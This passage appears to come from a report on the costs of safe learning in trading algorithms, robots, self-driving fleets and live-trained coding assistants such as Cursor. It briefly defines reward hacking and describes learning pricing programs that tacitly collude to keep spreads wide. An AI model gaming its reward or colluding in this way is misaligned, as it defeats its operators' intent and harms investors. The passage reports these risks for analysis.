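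This matters most for large orders. In a replay, the fund's program can buy all 10,000 shares, but the next recorded price is from a market where nobody bought them. If that price is still $20.01, the program learns that a large purchase has no lasting effect, and it will trade too fast in live use. Orders that wait for a seller are no easier to test, because the record cannot show whether anyone would have sold to the fund at its bid, or whether seeing a large bid would have led sellers to ask for more.

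Engineers can add a formula for the missing effect, such as a one-cent price rise for every 5,000 shares bought. If the true effect is two cents, the program will still trade too fast. The firm can estimate the formula only from orders it has actually placed, and a cautious firm has placed few large ones. It can also fill the simulator with programs that imitate other traders, but these react only in ways its engineers anticipated. Alibaba's bidding simulator had a similar weakness, since it kept market prices fixed.

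### Small trials and secret results

There are few public figures on what live exploration costs in trading because firms keep their strategies secret. A rival that knows how a program trades can trade against it. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its main rule on automated orders, lists confidentiality among the reasons customers wanted direct electronic access to exchanges. A trading firm that measured a loss like Meta's 0.5 per cent would have little reason to publish it.

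Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that it supervises and that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The firms introduced new algorithms slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many scrutinised an algorithm as closely as a new one before using it in another market, even if it had been used elsewhere for years. The FCA gives no figures for how much the pilots lost or how long they delayed each release.

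A small pilot also limits what a firm can learn. With an order for 100 shares, the firm can check that its software works, which was the purpose of the pilots the FCA describes, but it learns very little about how the market would respond to an order for 10,000. The online shop could make up for a small trial by running it longer, but a trader who tests only small orders may never learn the cost of large ones.

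Firms therefore rely heavily on simulation, and the FCA found that the quality of these simulations varied. Some firms replayed periods of market stress and quickly added new ones. Others used unsophisticated tests or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on their suppliers' tests.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure of an automated trading system in live use happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a mistake in how new software was released.

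Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme opening on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight installed the code a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work.

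When the market opened on August 1, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight's engineers then made the failure worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to an earlier version is normally a safeguard, but here it started Power Peg on those servers too.

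During the 45-minute failure, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

The SEC found that several ordinary controls were missing. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Staff had to watch a screen that gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written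 guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live system over a weekend. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of Knight's trading loss, so the loss gave firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty.

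Knight's program followed fixed instructions rather than learning, and it sent the orders by mistake, so the $460 million loss came from weak release controls, not from exploration. The case matters for learning systems because every update to one is also a release. A firm that retrains its program each night has many more chances to make a mistake like Knight's than a firm that changes its code twice a year.

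### The rules on live orders

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) was already in force when Knight failed. It applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's controls must check that the order does not exceed a preset credit or capital limit and does not look like an error. The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

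The European Union's rules cover in more detail how firms build and change their algorithms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm must use an environment separate from its live systems to test whether an algorithm behaves as intended. A person chosen by senior management must approve each deployment and each substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, the number of instruments and trading venues it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

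The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires several further controls:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | Turns a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it on again |
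| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of an unexpected event |
| Kill functionality | Lets the firm cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately |

A program can still explore under these controls by varying the size and timing of its orders within the limits, much as Alibaba's bidder explored inside a safety zone. The controls mainly limit how much damage a trial can do before a person or another program stops it. But they rule out some informative trials, such as an order large enough to show how the market reacts under strain. Firms must also monitor their own trading for signs of market manipulation, and a program that places and cancels orders to see how others react could easily trigger an alert.

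The testing rules affect learning more directly. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says firms must retest an algorithm after a "material change". It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes for which firms should consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

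If every retraining counted as material, a program that retrained each night would need about 250 rounds of testing and approval a year. A firm could automate most of the tests, but a person would still have to authorise each release. Updates every few minutes, like those of ByteDance's recommendation system, would be impossible. A firm can avoid some of these rounds by testing a range of settings in advance and letting the program move only within it, but the program then cannot adopt a better setting outside the range without a new test.

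Firms can also separate the part that learns from the part that trades. ESMA reports that some market participants use reinforcement learning and other advanced methods to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders. Fixed limits still apply to those orders, whatever the signals. ESMA expects firms to have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override on their own. It also wants firms to check the running total when a program splits a large order into smaller ones. Knight lacked this check, which prevents a program stuck in a loop from continuing to buy.

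### What the controls cost

The SEC estimated in 2010 that a broker would spend an average of $51,000 to build or substantially upgrade its technology and $47,300 a year to maintain it. Across 1,375 brokers, that comes to about $70 million up front and $65 million a year. Knight's loss was about seven times the annual cost for the whole industry.

These averages are low because the SEC believed that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. One firm that commented on the proposal expected outside suppliers to charge more than $1 million a year, and another expected suitable systems to cost more than $2 million a year. The SEC accepted that some brokers would pay such amounts. It expected a new system to take about three months to build and an upgrade about two weeks.

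Even at $2 million a year, controls are worth buying for a large firm if they prevent a loss like Knight's at least once every 230 years. A small firm with only $10 million in capital can't lose more than that, and its broker or trading partners must absorb the rest. For that firm, the same controls are worth buying only if they prevent ruin at least once every five years. Firms that can cause losses larger than their capital therefore have less reason to buy protection.

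Delay is the other main drawback. Exchanges generally fill orders at the same price in the order they arrive, so a tiny delay can lose a trade, which makes the race highly decisive in the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues. According to WatersTechnology's *Aite*, the research firm Aite estimated before the rule that a typical connection through a broker's systems took 4 to 8 milliseconds, when the fastest traders already measured their speed in microseconds. The SEC conceded that its rule would probably slow orders, make trading more expensive and reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers, and that some smaller firms might have to trade less.

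### Whether common rules removed the advantage of skipping controls

Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first, even though the broker was legally responsible for every order. Traders called this "naked" access, and the SEC cited an estimate that it accounted for 38 per cent of daily trading in US shares. At 1,000 orders a second, a faulty program could place $720 million of average-sized orders in two minutes.

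Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the danger. The SEC feared that without a rule "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it too. The SEC's concern closely matches the race model, but it is limited evidence because the SEC was predicting what brokers might do, and the 38 per cent includes customers who ran their own checks.

The rule banned naked access, so brokers could no longer lawfully attract customers by offering it. This removed the largest advantage of skipping controls, but some traders could still be faster than others. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) quotes Adam Afshar, head of an AI-based trading firm, who argued that the rule could create a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded faster than their customers. One firm that commented on the proposal expected some algorithmic traders to register as brokers for this reason.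 They would still have to check their orders, but could run the checks on their own machines. Competition would then reward firms for faster checks, which is much less dangerous than rewarding firms for skipping them.

Firms can still compete by doing the minimum, because both sets of rules let each firm choose most of its own limits, and a looser limit interrupts trading less often. Knight's compliance department had reviewed its systems and concluded that they satisfied the Market Access Rule, without considering what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned.

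More recent reviews have found better compliance, but not everywhere. In 2025 the FCA judged that all ten firms it reviewed had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, though the firms' sophistication and compliance varied widely. It asked two of them for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make the necessary improvements (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). In the EU, national regulators carried out a joint review in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA reports that most firms had built the required checks into their trading, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". In late 2026 the FCA also found weak testing of trading algorithms at individual banks, according to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*.

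These findings suggest that common rules did more to reduce the advantage of skipping order checks, which an exchange or regulator can observe in operation, than the advantage of skipping testing, which happens inside the firm. None of these reviews provides a count of trading errors before and after the rules took effect, so they don't show how many failures the rules prevented.

### Harm that order limits miss

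Limits on individual orders do little to prevent harm that builds up from many trades that each look reasonable. Rawat gives the example of algorithmic collusion, citing 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues. Independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate or exchanging messages.

The same thing could happen between market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell a share at any time and earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose two of them each use a learning program, and investors trade 10,000 shares an hour. If the gap is four cents, each firm handles half the shares and earns half the gap, two cents, on each one, or $100 an hour. If one firm narrows its gap to three cents, it wins all the trades and earns $150 an hour. Its rival then matches it, and each earns only $75. After enough trials, both programs may learn that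 narrowing the gap raises profit for an hour but lowers it afterwards, so they leave it at four cents and investors pay $200 an hour instead of $150.

Less exploration would not necessarily help investors. A greedy program that began with a four-cent gap might never try three cents. The controls in RTS 6 would not detect a problem, because each quote is small, correctly priced by the program's own standards and well inside the price collar. Each firm monitors only its own trading and that of its clients, and cannot see what its rival's program has learned.

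It is hard to tell from outside whether this happens in real markets. A wide gap may mean only that a share is risky to hold, and regulators would need to examine both programs to learn why neither narrowed it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little scrutiny for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not treat trading algorithms as high-risk, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. In its own guidance, ESMA asks firms to consider signals from reinforcement learning when they set order limits, but those limits are meant to stop mistaken orders and malfunctions, and a program that has learned to keep prices high is making neither kind of error.

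## What safe learning has cost in robotics and self-driving cars

A moving machine that learns by trying new actions can break things and injure people. Learning this way is also slow, because a robot arm makes one attempt at a time and someone may have to put the object back before the next. Self-driving cars have the same problems at higher speeds, among people who never agreed to take part.

### Limits inside the learning rule

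Because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only reward, it guarantees nothing about safety, either during training or afterwards, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, and a limit on it. The program should

maximise E[r₁ + … + r_T] while keeping E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where r is the reward and c the safety cost at each step, T is the number of steps in an attempt, E is the average over many attempts, and d is the limit. In the simulated tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, a robot incurs a cost when it touches or moves a hazard, leaves a safe area or goes too fast.

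Lagrangian methods train the program to maximize reward minus λ times cost, and raise the penalty weight λ whenever the cost is above the limit. Suppose a fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, a slow route has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 2. If λ starts at zero, the robot takes the fast route, at twice the permitted cost, and doesn't switch to the slow one until λ passes 1. The finished program may be safe, but the robot has broken the limit many times during training, which matters a great deal if it trains in a warehouse rather than a simulator.

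*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe learning methods, measures both how early a program performs well and how far it exceeds its limit during training. On eight simulated tasks, a method called P3O had the highest average learning efficiency and learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five tasks, but it also had the most violations on seven. On a task that sets a speed limit for a simulated humanoid, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. All but one of the methods broke the limit during training on that task, but all met it at the end, so a test of the finished programs would have missed the violations.

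Every program in this comparison had some safeguard, so the results don't show what a program loses by having one. But a firm that chose among these methods for speed would have picked the one that did the most damage.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a method designed for humanoid and flying robots. If the robot starts with a safe policy, the method keeps safety violations within a set bound throughout training, with high probability. If the first policy is unsafe, violations shrink to that bound over time. As with the hard constraints discussed earlier, safe learning is much easier from a safe starting point.

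### People who watch the robots

Engineers often protect real robots with simpler measures. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers scaled down the robot's movements and set limits on where its hand could go. If the hand stayed outside those limits for several steps in a row, they ended the attempt and reset the equipment. Each reset protects the robot but takes time it could have spent learning.

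The usual safeguard is a person who takes over when the robot is about to fail. Many of these robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *BEE* (2026) describes free exploration as far too costly on real robots. In its method, a vision-language-action model proposes each movement, a second program learns to improve on it, and a person corrects mistakes. The second program stays close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom to explore where they vary.

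This method succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time on average across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two other methods that used the same amount of live data. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real tasks. Making better use of human corrections both improved learning and reduced supervision, which supports the view that learning can be kept safe without much loss of performance or much human supervision.

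Robots can also keep working while they learn. *Mulligan* (2026) gave robots more practice in situations they handled badly, with an operator watching every attempt. The robots and their operators together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts at three tasks, including threading a nut. The failures included irreversible mistakes, such as knocking an object off the table. Operators generally controlled the robots for a smaller share of the time in each successive round, but they still had to watch.

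That makes labour the main cost of this safeguard, and it grows with the fleet. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports that 16 two-armed robots, sharing their experience and learning partly from human interventions, reached an average success rate of 95 per cent on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that improve a shared policy from records of their own successes and failures, without new demonstrations or corrections. If each supervisor can watch only one robot, a fleet of that size needs 96 supervisors. A firm that lets each supervisor watch ten would save 86 salaries, but its supervisors would be slower to notice a failure.

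*ROVE* (2026) found that people who take over a humanoid robot just before it fails often make hesitant, inefficient or wrong movements, which the robot then learns if it copies them. The paper's method therefore estimates how useful each recorded movement was before the robot learns from it.

Most of these studies measure success at the task. A robot that restocks a shelf correctly 95 times in 100 may still have swung its arm close to a customer's head, which its success rate would not show.

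### How fleets of cars learn

Most self-driving cars learn only through central software updates. The cars record what happens on the road, engineers select useful recordings and retrain the software on them, and the company sends the new version to the fleet. Because the software does not change between updates, a company explores mainly by putting an unproven version on public roads or by sending its cars somewhere new.

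The usual limits all reduce the miles a fleet can cover. At Uber's test centre in Tempe, Arizona, the software would run only on routes that staff had first mapped by driving them manually. Uber also ruled out motorways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 mph. It employed 254 operators for 40 cars, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

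Serious crashes are so rare that a company must drive a very long way to show that its cars are safe. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better. In early 2017 Uber's fleet was covering just over 20,000 miles a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. At that rate it would have needed 240 years. Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, was adding 50 million miles a quarter by October 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and could cover the distance in 15 months. A cautious company therefore can't prove that its cars are safe enough for wide use until it has already put many of them on the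 road.

### Uber's missing safeguards

On the night of the 2018 crash in Tempe, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one employee behind the wheel. Its sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

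The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision entirely, which was no longer possible. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It added that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, especially when failures are rare.

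Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. With two people in each car, the same staff could have covered only half as many hours of driving. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees objected to the change on safety grounds.

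There is good evidence that Uber felt pressure to catch its rivals. Lee (2018) reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles between interventions by the operator. In California, Waymo's cars averaged 5,600 miles between interventions, and cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, averaged 1,250. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but hardly differently enough to explain such a gap. Uber nevertheless planned to launch a service in Arizona by December 2018. Sherman (2018) described an internal email in which the sender complained that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February 2018.

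Business Insider reported in 2018 that some managers at Uber's self-driving unit feared the company's new chief executive would close it because it was so far behind. The report drew on documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It said managers planned a demonstration ride for him and asked engineers to limit jolts and other "bad experiences". Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They gave safety as the reason, since sudden braking could cause crashes. Some staff also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber disputed parts of the account and said only a few people had received such bonuses.

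Texts from a trade secrets trial support the same conclusion. CBS News reported that Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work until 2017, wrote of the need to "take all the shortcuts we can find". According to Levine and Somerville, he also told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the work was a race. But both men had lost those posts before Uber removed the second operator, so the texts show the company's earlier attitude but not why it made that decision.

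This fits the race model's prediction that a weak competitor cuts safety most. But the NTSB blamed a poor safety culture and did not say competition had caused it. Waymo had many of the same rivals and far fewer interventions. The radar interference and the false alarms were also engineering problems, which Uber might have handled badly even without rivals.

Cutting these safeguards saved Uber little compared with what it lost. Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When testing resumed nine months later, Uber kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. It had changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also removed the one-second pause, and reported that false alarms did not increase at this lower speed. Waymo and General Motors had never stopped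 their tests. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

### Cruise and the loss of its permit

Cruise lost its permit in 2023 because of how it dealt with regulators as well as how its car behaved. In August, California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

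In its first reports to federal regulators, Cruise did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying its cars were not safe for public use and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country. It later paid $2 million in federal penalties, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

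Cruise had expanded quickly, but its case is weaker evidence than Uber's that competition made companies less careful on the road. Cruise's software had misread a rare situation, and a slower company's software might have done the same. The case shows more clearly that a permit gives a regulator a direct way to punish a company that hides a failure, since losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than any fine.

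### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has expanded in stages, adding areas and cities as its record has grown. By August 2026 it had cars in 15 US cities, and they kept encountering situations their software had no set response for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

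The best independent evidence on the safety of Waymo's cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

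Expansion still brings more crashes in total. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although crashes per mile fell and most were minor.

Waymo kept its lead despite its caution. In 2018 its cars already needed human intervention far less often than Uber's, and eight years later it was running a large driverless service after Uber and Cruise had both stopped competing. But Waymo had funding from Alphabet, Google's parent company. A smaller firm might not have survived so many years of testing with so little revenue.

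### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (Techdirt, 2025). In September 2026 the service began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The next day the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, said it was evaluating the launch, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). By mid-November Cybercabs had been in eight crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

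People still help run these services remotely, which lets a company supervise more cars with fewer staff. But remote staff can also cause crashes. Walford (2026) writes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that the crash reports Tesla filed in 2026 include one that Tesla classified as a remote-operator collision.

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that drives a customer's car while the customer watches the road. Uber had to pay hundreds of operators to do this job, whereas Tesla's customers pay Tesla, and their cars can supply far more miles than a test fleet. This lowers Tesla's cost of learning, but it relies on the kind of monitoring that the NTSB found people do badly, and pedestrians and other drivers have no say in it.

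*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags deployed while Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use. Such crashes rose 186 per cent on city streets and 160 per cent on highways from a year earlier, which Motorhead says was faster than the growth in miles. Part of the rise may reflect harder driving, since the share of miles on city streets and other non-highway roads grew from 36 to 42 per cent. Tesla says its software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

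### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

It is tempting to rank these companies by crashes per mile, but the available figures measure different things:

| Fleet | Crashes per million miles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, from the insurers' study | 1.28 | Driverless cars in the areas Waymo has chosen |
| Human drivers, from the same study | 4.06 | The study's own comparison group |
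| Uber, early 2018 | About 67 | The email's figure of one hit every 15,000 miles, with an operator on board |
| Tesla Cybercab, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Eight crashes, with no mileage to divide them by |

Uber's figure may include scrapes that wouldn't be counted in the insurers' study. It also understates how often the software would have crashed on its own, because operators prevented some crashes by taking over. Drivers of Tesla's supervised cars also prevent some crashes, so the cars' record doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

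Crash rates also depend on where a fleet drives. A fleet that avoids highways has fewer high-speed crashes, and one that avoids snow has fewer skids. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to Waymo's good average in the insurers' study. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, and a crash in an empty car can't injure anyone inside it. Injuries per mile would therefore fall if Waymo ran more empty cars, even if they drove no better.

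Even if Tesla published the Cybercab's mileage, eight crashes would be too few to estimate its crash rate precisely. They would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than half the observed rate to about twice it. Waymo's crash rate over 50 million miles implies about 64 crashes, which narrows the range to about a quarter above or below the observed rate.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, make the strongest argument against caution in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in the United States every year. If self-driving cars are already slightly safer than human drivers and improve with use, each year of delay leads to more deaths, both because people keep driving themselves and because the cars learn more slowly.

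Kalra and Groves built a model to estimate these losses. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, it varies how widely the cars spread, how much they change the amount people travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios:

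| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect, or about 90% safer |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, five years before the late scenario begins. Early release saved more lives than late release in most of the 500 scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The two policies could save about the same number of lives if the cars improved quickly without wide use, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible.

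The argument depends on the cars being safer than people on the day of release, so it doesn't apply to Uber's cars in 2018, which could barely go 13 miles without help. Kalra and Groves also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a human driver. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

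Kalra herself also objected that a backlash after an early crash could stop the industry altogether. RAND's two scenarios allow a rough test. Suppose early release risks a backlash so severe that the cars never return and save no one, while late release carries no such risk. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash was above 47 per cent. If the backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, early release would be no worse than waiting.

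So far, setbacks have mainly hurt the company responsible. Waymo kept testing after Uber's crash in Tempe and kept expanding after Cruise lost its permit. But the Tempe crash did help opponents in Congress who had stalled a bill to speed up the rollout of self-driving cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) noted that critics questioned why one death drew so much attention when drivers killed almost 6,300 pedestrians in the United States in the year of the crash.

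Neither scenario has happened. Waymo's cars drive 200 million miles a year, about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused two or three deaths over that distance, so Waymo must have saved few lives so far. RAND's argument is about what wider use could achieve, and it is relevant to how quickly a proven fleet should grow. It is a much weaker reason to remove a second operator or an emergency brake from an unproven fleet, because those safeguards somewhat reduce the miles a company drives but do not keep its cars off the road for 20 years.

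### What permits and crash reports changed

When Uber began testing, a company could choose how much oversight it faced by choosing where to test. California required a permit, and Uber lost access to the state's roads after testing without one. Arizona required much less. A company document quoted in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* gave a "favorable regulatory environment" as a reason for testing around Phoenix. Federal rules added little oversight. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them, and by late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held testing permits in California. In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB urged it to require risk management for testing on public roads.

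Permits gave companies a financial reason to protect people who were not their customers, because a company whose permit is suspended loses all its revenue in that state. This deterrent is much weaker for a newcomer with a dozen cars than for a company with a large service, although liability and insurance, which a later section covers, may still make the newcomer careful.

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The public knows about Tesla's remote-operator collision because of these reports. Rivals can read them too, so they know more about a firm's safety than the race model assumes. But the reports come only after a crash, and they don't show how much testing a company skipped, how many cars each remote operator watches, or how often a car nearly hit someone.

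Companies may also try to improve whatever figures regulators collect. California has long required them to report how often a person has to take over from the software, and much of the industry treated miles without help as a measure of progress. An operator who hesitates to take the wheel improves this measure but makes the test more dangerous. Uber later acknowledged that some of its own measures had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider.

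## Chatbots and coding assistants that learn from their users

Chatbots and coding assistants receive far more feedback than robots do, because millions of people react to their output every day. A programmer keeps a suggested line of code or deletes it, and a chatbot's user presses thumbs-up or complains. To train a model on these reactions, a company has to turn them into a reward signal, the number that training tries to increase. A badly chosen reward may lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises the number without doing what the company intended.

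### Turning reactions into a number

Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25 per cent likely to accept it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward from showing the suggestion is

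0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which requires exploration, so the model's suggestions vary at random. Training makes suggestions that earned high rewards more likely and the others less likely. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and a bad suggestion usually distracts a programmer for only a moment.

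The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to dismiss. If they had accepted 30 per cent of the old model's suggestions, for example, they would have rejected about 30 per cent fewer suggestions after the retraining.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

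Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from users' sessions with the current version. It converts the users' responses into rewards and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

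In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training made the model's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. All three figures measure how well the tool served the programmer at the time, so an edit with a security flaw that nobody noticed would count as a success.

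Most of Composer's training takes place outside live use. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, Composer 2 learned from additional code and then from simulated programming sessions. It scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. This gain and the A/B results use different measures, but together they suggest that a coding company could give up live learning and still improve its model quickly. Simulation is also easier to contain, because Cursor runs each simulated session in its own virtual machine and filters its internet traffic, whereas a faulty command in live use can damage a customer's files.

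### Two cases of reward hacking

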